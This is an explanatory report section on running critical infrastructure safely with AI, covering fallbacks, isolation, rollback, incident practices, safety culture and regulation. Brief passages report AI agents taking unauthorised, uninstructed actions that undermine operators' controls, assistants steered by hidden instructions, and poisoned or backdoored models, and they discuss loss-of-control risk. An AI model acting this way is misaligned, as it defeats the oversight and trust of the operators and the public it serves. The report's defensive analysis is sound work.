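In a more recent air traffic control case, again without AI, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for almost five hours on 13 November 2026. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary cause that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. A contractor's technician installing a router in Arkansas did not know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. He forced the installation through, which flooded a backup copper line with messages that then spread across the network. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility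 between two types of router.

The fault spread partly through the backup line. A fallback for an AI could also spread a fault if the two share a network, for instance by passing on the AI's bad commands. The fallback is safer if staff can run it with the AI's connections unplugged.

Other parts of the fallback worked. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that some radio and radar links stayed up, and controllers used them to land nearly 3,500 aircraft already in the air. L3Harris contained the fault within hours by blocking traffic from two suspected sites and disabling a function on about 60 routers. Departures resumed at 20:15, but airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*. Restoring normal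 service took days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

### Running in isolation for weeks or months

Hydro's experience is close to what the US government now asks infrastructure operators to plan for. CISA's CI Fortify initiative, launched on 5 May 2026, assumes that in a conflict, attackers already have some access to the operational network, and that operators cannot rely on telephone networks, the internet or their vendors. The goal, as CyberScoop quotes it from the agency's website, is "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated".

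Isolation means disconnecting operational technology (OT) from business and outside networks while the essential service continues. If isolation fails, operators need to recover by replacing damaged systems or moving to manual work. They are supposed to document their systems, back up critical files and practise both. According to POWER, CISA also warns that restoring a system may require contact with a licensing server, so operators need to plan for that. In October 2025, Australia had already set a target of three months in isolation.

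The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guide describes a gradual isolation for an imaginary transmission company:

1. Remote workers lose access to the operational network.
2. Office staff lose remote access to it.
3. The company cuts all links between its operational and other networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other companies' operational networks.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

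The guide does not cover how these steps affect AI, but the consequences are fairly clear. An assistant that runs on a vendor's servers becomes unavailable by the third step. A load-forecasting model on the company's own computers keeps running, but may lose its weather data and become stale. Each step should therefore come with a list of the AI systems it disables or makes unreliable.

Staffing is harder to solve. In the pumping example, running all 40 stations by hand takes ten people at any time. A week has 168 hours, so ten posts need at least 42 people working 40 hours each, with no allowance for illness. A utility could borrow staff from its neighbours for a storm, but in a national crisis the neighbours would need their own staff.

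Some people in the security industry doubt that isolation is enough. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that attackers have often moved through trusted connections or stolen credentials long before a crisis response begins. Disconnecting the network would then leave them inside it. JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense wrote in POWER that most utilities are less isolated than they assume, and that audits often find undisclosed connections.

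Both men work for companies that sell security, but they are probably right. The Australian guidance acknowledges that operators may struggle at first and that complete isolation may not be feasible for widely scattered sites. It recommends strong encryption on links that must stay open. Isolation still helps against an intruder who needs instructions from outside, and a utility that practises it learns what it can do without its AI.

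### Finding a clean version

After an outage like the one CrowdStrike's faulty update caused in 2024, engineers know which file was bad and which version came before it, but an AI that keeps learning may have no obvious clean version to restore.

A utility might retrain its load-forecasting model every week. In week 10, an engineer discovers that a major meter has been reading too low since week 3 because of a fault or an attack. Every version since then has learned from bad data. If the utility keeps the last eight versions, from weeks 3 to 10, it has no clean one left. If it keeps twelve, it can restore the version from week 2. But a data centre connected in week 6, so that version is stale and its forecasts will be too low.

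The best repair is usually to start from the week 2 version and retrain it on corrected data. To do this, the utility must have kept the training data as well as the models, and recorded where each reading came from. If nobody can recover the true readings, engineers can leave that meter out and accept a less accurate model.

Engineers often don't know which version first had the fault. They can find it by testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the range, which takes about four tests for twelve versions. This works only if a test reveals the fault, and a test may miss a hidden backdoor. In that case, engineers would have to restore a version from before the attacker could have had access. At Hydro, the attackers sent their infected email about three months before the attack, so eight weeks of backups might not have been enough.

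A backup doesn't help if it reads the same damaged data as the main system. In January 2023 the FAA's system for sending safety notices to pilots failed. Technicians switched to the backup, which also failed because it was trying to read the same damaged file, according to a source in Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by 2 contractors* (2023). The FAA halted departures for about 90 minutes. An AI model rolled back to last month's version would have the same problem if it still retrieved a tampered manual.

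### Checks before the AI comes back

On 16 October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents, grouped into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They use the term "super intelligence" because an executive order tells federal agencies to say that instead of "artificial intelligence". The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices in detail, and the advice on restarting is the most useful part for infrastructure:

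- Rebuild from verified copies of the model, the software around it and the settings of its tools.
- Confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism all work.
- Replay the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it.
- Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

Replaying the incident is a good test for the grid assistant too. Engineers would give it the stale topology note again, with line C out, and check that the comparison with live breakers blocks the advice to open line A. Passing this test shows only that the failure will not recur in the same form, so the AI should still return in stages. It could start in shadow mode, then give advice that staff check by hand, and regain control of equipment last. The shift manager should be able to stop the return at any stage, since a senior manager may be more aware of the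 cost of running without the AI.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices are aimed mainly at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly before release, rather than at utilities, although they may also apply to those who deploy such agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. A stale load forecast does not meet this definition. Neither does an assistant that an attacker steers with hidden instructions, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. Most cases of wrong, stale or compromised AI in infrastructure therefore fall outside the definition, even where the practices would help.

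An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices also neglect outsiders. He says four AI laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and that about half reached an outside party. He also says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. The practices do call for notifying affected parties, but a utility whose systems were breached would need to find and contain the intrusion itself.

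NIST plans further guidance and may add a part on AI misuse and malfunction to its main incident guide, alongside one on cyberattacks, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This matters because an AI can fail without an attacker. Slides that the investment organisation In-Q-Tel (2026) showed at the May workshop list data drift and user error among the causes of AI incidents, alongside deliberate attacks such as data poisoning. A utility whose response plan starts only when it detects an intruder could leave a stale model running for weeks.

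### Exercises

In-Q-Tel also presented a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI failure. Such tabletop exercises are cheap and good at exposing confusion about who may decide, and workshop participants recommended more of them, but they cannot show whether a crew can run the pumps without the AI. Few results seem to have been published from live exercises in which crews work without AI, so there is little evidence on how long a control room takes to withdraw an AI or how well it copes afterwards.

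A utility can produce that evidence itself with a drill on a mild day with spare capacity. A trainer switches off the AI without warning the shift, times each of the six steps and has the crew run the service by hand for several hours. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together, because testing one at a time may miss dependencies between them. It also recommends storing a paper copy of the plan securely, because the network that holds the electronic copy may have failed.

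An outage at the two main Dallas airports in September 2025 shows what such a test can reveal. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that the FAA blamed L3Harris for failing to ensure that the system's redundancies worked. American Airlines' chief operating officer said that two cut cables had disabled both the primary and secondary data paths, and that the FAA's alternative method of releasing flights was extremely slow. The ground stop lasted about five hours, and American cancelled more than 530 flights that day. Testing the backup on a quiet night would probably have exposed the faulty redundancy, and an hour on the slow method would have shown how few flights it could handle.

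## How organisations keep or lose their safeguards

A drill shows only that a safeguard worked on the day of the drill. A control room might pass every test in March and still be badly exposed by November. In between, someone might switch off the check that compares topology notes with live breaker positions because it blocked good advice, and the engineer who kept the notes up to date might retire, all without anyone deciding to make the service less safe. Researchers have studied this kind of decay for decades, mostly by investigating past disasters.

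### How safeguards decay

Safety work takes time now, and its benefit is that an accident doesn't happen later. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a project runs late, the lost time therefore often comes out of safety margins. At Chernobyl, the plant postponed a planned safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift did not recognise the danger the delay had created.

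Organisations also get used to small deviations, accepting a degraded state as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for.

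A record without accidents is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose each skipped check on a topology note carries a 1 in 500 chance of a blackout. After 100 skipped checks, there is still an 82 per cent chance of no blackout (0.998¹⁰⁰). A manager who initially gave equal odds to skipping being harmless or carrying this risk should now put the chance that it is harmless at only 55 per cent. If the risk is real and operators skip ten checks a week, the chance of at least one blackout within a year is about 65 per cent.

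An organisation can also change its measurements so that they no longer show a problem. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. A utility does something similar if it raises the threshold of a drift alarm because the alarm keeps sounding. Raising it may be right, but someone should first have to show that the alarms were false.

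Split responsibility makes these changes hard to notice. In the grid control room, the vendor maintains the model, the IT staff maintain the link to the breaker data, and the planning engineers write the notes. If the link fails and the comparison stops, each group may find its own part in order.

Paperwork can hide gaps in safeguards. Kroll and colleagues borrow the phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" for records that people produce without controlling any risk. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites Kenneth Bamberger's research on how companies' routines can filter out the risk information that regulators want. Staff will nearly always answer yes on a monthly form about whether they have reviewed the AI's advice. Asking how often they rejected the advice, and requiring a recent example, would be better because those answers are harder to give without doing the review.

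### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs. No AI was involved, but the decisions that led to the crashes show how an organisation can mishandle automation. This account draws mainly on the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

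The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, and the pilots could not recover.

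| Date | What happened | What it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Boeing agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if pilots moving to the MAX needed simulator training | Boeing's willingness to admit that pilots needed training |
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" | The assumption that pilots would be the backup |
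| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact" | Scrutiny by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a version with more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual | Analysis of failures, which Boeing did not repeat, and pilots' knowledge of the system |
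| August 2017 | Boeing found that the alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet, and later planned to fix it in 2020 | The pilots' means of spotting a bad sensor |

Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. The ten-second result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents, but the House Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and no rule required Boeing to do so. The FAA officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual learned of the more powerful version only after the Lion Air crash.

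Much of this information reached someone who could have acted on it. The FAA delegates certification work to Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, who act on its behalf. One of them asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS, and another raised concerns about faulty readings after a test flight in 2016. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some delegation is probably unavoidable because a regulator can't employ enough engineers to check everything, but delegates need to be able to report bad news without risking their careers.

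Responsibility was also unclear at the top. The chief project engineer, who approved the more powerful version, told investigators that he had not known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had depended on engineers who did not report to him.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same malfunction. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electrical power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention cutting the power, so the next crew did not have that information.

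The Committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing was not the only organisation at fault. For example, a Lion Air mechanic submitted photographs of a different aircraft as evidence that he had installed the sensor correctly. But Boeing has since accepted full responsibility in court for the Ethiopian crash (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). A Chicago jury awarded one victim's family $29 million in August 2026 (CP24, 2026, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*). The criminal proceedings against the company ended in November 2025 (Swissinfo, *Boeing muss nach 737-MAX-Absturz Opferfamilie 29 Millionen zahlen*).

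In March 2016, Boeing made a system more powerful but kept the analysis it had done for the weaker version. An infrastructure operator could easily make the same mistake. For example, a utility might let its grid assistant issue switching orders based on tests done when it could only give advice.

### "Unsafe at any AUC" and the argument about catastrophe

In *Unsafe at Any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues think the AI field is repeating mistakes that accident investigators have documented for decades. The title plays on *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about cars. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another. They argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe whatever its score.

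One paper lists six lessons that organisations have failed to learn. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth and speed over safety, work in a permanent rush, and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators and users. One of the paper's AI examples is a health care model that used past spending to estimate how sick patients were. US health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers missed this even though they were worried about bias.

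The evidence comes mostly from published accounts of disasters, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the MAX. These accounts show that the six conditions often come before a disaster, but not how often organisations in the same condition avoid one. Many companies are constantly under time pressure, and most of them never have a fatal accident. To find out how much each condition adds to the risk, researchers would need to compare similar organisations that did and did not have accidents. The paper is more useful as a checklist than for predicting which operator will fail.

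The paper by Kroll and colleagues is weakest on catastrophic risk. They "reject questions of risk 'from AI,' as a disaster in itself", as well as risk from hypothetical future inventions, especially when these distract from real systems. They describe concern about existential risk as an organised and influential movement that ignores the lessons of safety science.

Some people worried about losing control of AI use safety science. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* is built on Leveson's theory and stresses both the systems in which people deploy AI and those people's ability to intervene, much as Kroll and colleagues would want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports growing evidence that AI systems have capabilities that could undermine human control, although these are still insufficient for a loss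 of control. It describes assessing this risk as more a matter of prediction than of empirical science. Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes some people's view that even a modest likelihood deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

The first of the six lessons also counts against dismissing the hazard of losing control of a powerful AI. Kroll and colleagues say that hazards are usually known before a disaster, but that organisations underestimate risk partly because they have limited imagination about what could go wrong. In 2016, a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that he did not think so. Hazard analysis is meant to find dangerous states before anyone has experienced them, so the absence of a past case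 is a poor reason to leave this one out.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control when AI disrupts their systems enough, even if no AI gains control. A utility that could no longer run its grid without an AI would fit that description fairly well, whatever the AI was trying to do.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody fully foresees. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another quickly and staff have little time to stop and think. Two small faults can then combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may be rare.

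Other researchers, including Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run dangerous systems, such as aircraft carriers, with few accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. As Kroll and colleagues summarise it, these organisations treat small irregularities as warnings and value maintenance as much as innovation. They spread safety duties widely but make clear who decides. They investigate failures to improve the system and don't treat blaming individuals as the main remedy.

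The two schools disagree about adding safeguards. High-reliability organisations use overlapping checks, but Perrow argues that each check adds complexity and can cause accidents of its own. The November 2026 ground stop gives his view some support, because the fault spread partly through a backup line. Leveson argues, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that a new control helps if engineers derive it from a model of the whole system and keep that model up to date. Removing a hazard is better still, because it can reduce both risk and complexity. For example, recording line outages in a form instead of free text would remove the source of some of the assistant's errors.

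Perrow's argument is a reason to be careful about what an AI connects. If ten systems cannot affect each other, a fault in one stays there. If an agent reads from and writes to all ten, a fault could pass between any of the 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2). An assistant that only reads can spread a fault only through the people who follow its advice. AI can also loosen or tighten coupling. A load forecast that gives an extra day's warning adds slack, while an agent that switches lines within seconds removes it.

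Operators in high-reliability organisations know their systems well because they handle them every day, and AI can take away that work. A vendor may also hold much of the knowledge about how the AI behaves. A utility that buys an AI to cut its training and maintenance budgets therefore gives up much of what made such organisations safe.

It is hard to tell from one operator's record which school is right, because twenty years without a major accident would be consistent with both. The two schools are also useful for somewhat different questions. Perrow's work is more useful to a utility deciding whether to connect an AI to its breakers. The high-reliability research helps more with deciding how to run the AI once it is connected.

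### Practices that resist decay

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as something managers can install, like an operating system. The following practices help only if the people who carry them out can change what happens.

Every AI system needs one named owner who knows what it is for, checks how well it works and can take it out of service. Toronto used an AI tool to predict when public beaches were safe for swimming. The developer claimed more than 90 per cent accuracy, but on most of the days when the water was unsafe, the beaches stayed open on the tool's assessment. AI as Normal Technology's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* reports that city officials never checked its performance over the summer. An owner who had to compare predictions with water tests every month would probably have noticed the errors. At the National Academies workshop, Missy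 Cummings proposed a chief AI officer for every organisation whose AI could cause harm. That would help a large utility, but one officer cannot know forty systems well, so each system would still need its own owner.

Change control means that nobody alters a system without a record, a test and an approval. For AI it has to cover more than the software version, because a one-line change to the standing instructions (the prompt) can alter thousands of answers.

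| What changes | Example | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the model behind the grid assistant | All test cases, including past incidents |
| Prompt | An engineer asks for shorter answers, and the assistant stops mentioning how old a note is | The same test cases, with a second person reading the answers |
| Data | The assistant starts reading notes from another region | Checks on the age, source and format of the notes |
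| Authority | The assistant may now issue orders it could previously only draft | The whole hazard analysis |
| Use | Planners start copying its summaries into their studies | Hazard analysis of the new use |

The rows for authority and use matter most, and they are the easiest to miss because the software may not have changed. Small changes need a quick route through the process, or staff will go around it. Vendors also make this harder, and one manager in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) said that they "change the model whenever they want". The contract terms and nightly test questions already discussed help with this.

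Staff also need authority to stop the AI without penalty. Challenger's engineers could object, but their objections did not decide anything. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend agreeing in advance which concerns will be decisive. Their model is the error budget that large internet companies use. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the engineers can delay new features. Managers can overrule them, but doing so has consequences, including a written review. A utility could allow its assistant five wrong recommendations a month and suspend it after the sixth until the owner has explained the errors. Getting managers to accept the limit before they are under pressure matters more than the exact number.

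Near-miss reporting gives an organisation warnings before anyone is hurt, as a full log entry might have done for Lion Air. Amy Edmondson of Harvard told the workshop that people often keep quiet because they fear looking incompetent or negative. Cristina Banks added that rewarding staff for being accident-free can discourage reporting. Aviation and medicine have schemes that protect people who report, and a utility could copy them.

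Reports of AI errors can rise even as the errors fall, so managers need to compare the reports with the log of rejected recommendations. Suppose operators reject 20 wrong recommendations a month and report two of them. After managers promise not to punish anyone, the operators reject 15 and report 12. Reports have risen sixfold, while errors have fallen by a quarter.

Independent safety staff should not depend for their careers on the managers whose projects they check, as Boeing's representatives did. They also need access to information and influence over decisions. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing an official dissenter did little if the group knew the dissent was only a role. A small water company can't afford a safety department, but several could share one sceptical engineer and agree to answer her objections in writing.

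### Unapproved AI, and what operators actually do

There is little evidence on how many infrastructure operators follow these practices for AI. At the 2024 National Academies workshop, speakers from medicine, occupational health and a laboratory operator said they were just beginning to build AI into their safety frameworks. Later evidence is better only on how much staff use AI without approval.

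Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations. All but one organisation reported unapproved AI use, and one participant put it at "close to 80 or 90%" of people. The exception had blocked unapproved tools early on. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations and write code. Some uploaded engineering drawings and commercially confidential material. Participants reported no serious harm. They usually attributed the unapproved use to slow approvals or inadequate approved tools, not bad intentions.

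| Measure | What the interviews found |
|---|---|
| Blocking | A few organisations blocked unapproved tools generally, others only some. Several feared that bans would push use onto personal phones |
| Monitoring | Common. One organisation's software flagged more than 1,300 possible data leaks within a month |
| Approved alternatives | Many offered one, usually Microsoft Copilot, but unapproved use continued |
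| Training | Widespread on handling data, but it rarely dealt with unapproved AI |
| Control of vendors' AI features | Weak. Some vendors switched features on before anyone had assessed them |

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that managers often cited the lack of visible harm as a reason to tolerate unapproved use. They call this "risk normalisation", which resembles what Vaughan found at NASA.

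The study relied on what senior people knew and were willing to admit, so it probably understates use on the front line. Participants reported no unapproved AI agents, but this is weak evidence that there were none. One participant said that staff had built their own systems for searching internal documents, and that managers heard of these only when the builders wanted to share them. Agents built for private use might stay hidden in the same way.

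A utility could start by giving staff a month to declare every AI tool they use, with no penalty, and then approve, replace or forbid each one. The answers would also show where the approved tools fall short. The utility should still block uploads of network drawings and similar material from the first day, because nobody can take back a drawing once it has left the company.

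## Rules, standards and the case that a deployment is safe

A utility may have to tell a regulator which AI tools its staff use, but for now the law requires little more. As of December 2026, most official documents on AI in infrastructure are advisory, and the strictest binding rules, the European Union's, do not yet apply.

| Rule or document | Status in December 2026 | What an operator must do | Does it cover the grid assistant? |
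|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure | Oversee the AI and keep its logs | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, AI literacy | Binding now | Take measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | Yes |
| New York's order of September 2026 | Binding now | List every AI use and disclose policies | Yes |
| US grid reliability standards | Binding now | Keep the grid secure, whatever tools it uses | Indirectly |
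| Guidance by CISA and partners, December 2025 | Voluntary | Nothing | Yes, as advice |
| NIST's infrastructure profile | In preparation | Nothing | Probably, as advice |

### Which systems the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are AI "safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Lawmakers said technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on another extension,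 because the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear.

The amendment also clarifies what a safety component is. It is a part that the provider, the company supplying the AI, intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or a part whose failure would endanger them. AI meant solely to assist users or improve efficiency has no safety function in this sense. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which date from May, give examples on both sides of the line:

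| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Spotting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Spotting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check |
| Translating between a transport control centre and its drivers | Forecasting grid imbalances, for example for 15-minute intervals |

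Some of these are hard to reconcile. The two anomaly detectors could easily be the same product with different descriptions. The Commission accepts that a bad imbalance forecast can affect grid stability, but sees no direct link to harm. It lists detecting worn parts among the safety functions, yet leaves out predictive maintenance for roads and pipelines because other safeguards work without it. Taking such safeguards into account is reasonable only if they are independent of the AI.

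The Commission would also apply the rules only where the user is an organisation that a member state has designated as critical. An AI that protects customers at a small water company could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to the same product at a large one. Member states may keep the designations confidential, so a vendor may not know which of its customers are designated. A designated buyer can still require compliance in its contract without revealing why.

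The guidelines are not final. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them a draft on 12 November, and the compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has promised the final version by the end of the year.

Under the present draft, the grid assistant with the stale topology note would probably not count as high-risk. Its vendor would describe it as a tool that helps operators, and the Commission excludes systems that only support or inform. However, the assistant could advise an operator to make a line live while a crew is working on it, and the law's definition includes parts whose failure endangers people, so a regulator could reasonably take either view.

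Existing products are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a vendor lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards. Operators therefore don't have to replace working equipment, but vendors also have a reason to leave an ageing model in place, and old models are more likely to be stale.

### Oversight and logs

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

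Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these protections. Reminders to verify made no difference to the students Skitka tested, and a lesson on the bias helped only partly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes how the Act unevenly divides responsibility for reducing the bias between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the AI. Deployers control much of what makes people rely too heavily on AI, including workload, staffing and time for manual practice.

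The duty to provide a safe stop is more useful, but a provider cannot fulfil it alone. When the AI at a pumping station halts, the water still has to flow, so the operator has to supply the controller or crew that takes over.

Deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, which predates this year's amendment. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, and a utility whose vendor hosts the model may hold very few. Six months of logs would have reached back to the infected email at Norsk Hydro, but investigating a forecast that goes wrong only in the coldest week of the year takes at least a year of records.

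### New York and the grid reliability standards

New York's order of 17 September covers far more systems than the EU's rules but so far only requires utilities to provide information. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the state's regulators define an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This definition clearly includes the grid assistant. Utilities had until mid-November to describe every use and disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the regulators will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The order's effect on safety therefore depends on what the regulators do with the answers.

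The US rules that probably matter most in a transmission control room were written for conventional software. NERC's reliability standards were voluntary during the 2003 blackout. The task force that investigated the blackout recommended making them mandatory, Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and the standards became enforceable in 2007. TOP-010, which took effect in 2018, requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm program has failed. FirstEnergy's operators had no such monitor in 2003. Another standard requires transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, including whether it could withstand the next failure.

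These duties apply whether or not the utility uses AI. A utility that followed the assistant's advice and left the grid insecure could not shift responsibility to the vendor. But the standards mainly cover the high-voltage network. Systems like Entergy's, which reroutes power between neighbourhoods, fall mostly under state regulation.

### What the voluntary guidance contains

Nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and Australia's cyber security agency, wrote the joint guidance of 3 December 2025. Its four principles are that operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether AI suits the task in operational technology (OT), set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies "encourage" operators to act on these principles and attach no penalties.

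The guidance is detailed, but one example suggests that an operator could easily follow it and still miss the main danger. In a fictional assessment of an AI that predicts generator failures, the targets are 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and 10 per cent better equipment effectiveness. The only risk listed under that heading is that staff replace equipment too early. The worse risk, that the AI misses a failure, is not listed there, and the assessment requires false alarms to be "rare" without giving a number.

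NIST's planned profile is at an earlier stage. In their concept note of 7 April 2026, Sheh and Stanley promise practices for operators "to consider" and help in explaining their needs to suppliers in terms the suppliers can act on. They list predictable behaviour, explainability, gradual rather than sudden loss of function, and fail-safe operation among the requirements to address. NIST's *Concept Note* page, last updated the same day, invites operators to join a discussion group but has no draft of the profile. NIST has since worked with the NSA and CISA on a separate project, the voluntary incident practices of October 2026. CISA's CI Fortify initiative on operating in isolation is also advisory.

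### A regulator that narrowed its permission

Regulators can also restrict an AI after allowing it to operate. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

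Waymo also has good evidence of safety. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But the cars rarely meet a closed freeway, so that average is weak evidence of how they behave at one. California's response seems sensible because it removed permission where the cars had gone wrong and left the rest of the service running.

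A utility regulator could treat an AI the same way, for example by suspending its authority to restore power after storms while letting it continue to adjust voltages. This requires a permission that the regulator can narrow. An inventory like New York's shows where the AI is used but does not make its use conditional on approval.

### Why functional-safety standards fit learned models badly

Engineers have well-established ways to show that a protective device is reliable enough. IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels. A device that is needed no more than once a year may fail at most 1 in 10 times at level 1, and at most 1 in 10,000 times at level 4. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of hardware, which wears out more or less at random. Software does not wear out, so the standard sets out how to specify, write, review and test it, with more rigour at higher levels.

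A neural network fits neither method, because its mistakes do not come from random wear and its developers never wrote a rule for each situation. A reviewer could read every line of the code that runs it and still not know when it will misread a topology note. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that engineers usually rely on understanding how software works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for learned behaviour. Retraining can also change the model's behaviour everywhere at once. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI even to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

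ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes: AI that engineers can develop under existing standards, AI that needs additional methods to make up for what those standards cannot check, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. The report also distinguishes uses, from AI that performs a safety function itself to AI so well separated that it cannot affect one. The grid assistant would fall between these extremes because it performs no safety function, but its bad advice could make the protective equipment act more often.

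This sorting is useful to utilities because they can often change how they use a technology more easily than they can change the technology itself. If a utility uses an ordinary relay to trip an overloaded line, it no longer has to prove that a neural network would do so. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, goes further and calls for developers to provide a structured argument that the AI is safe.

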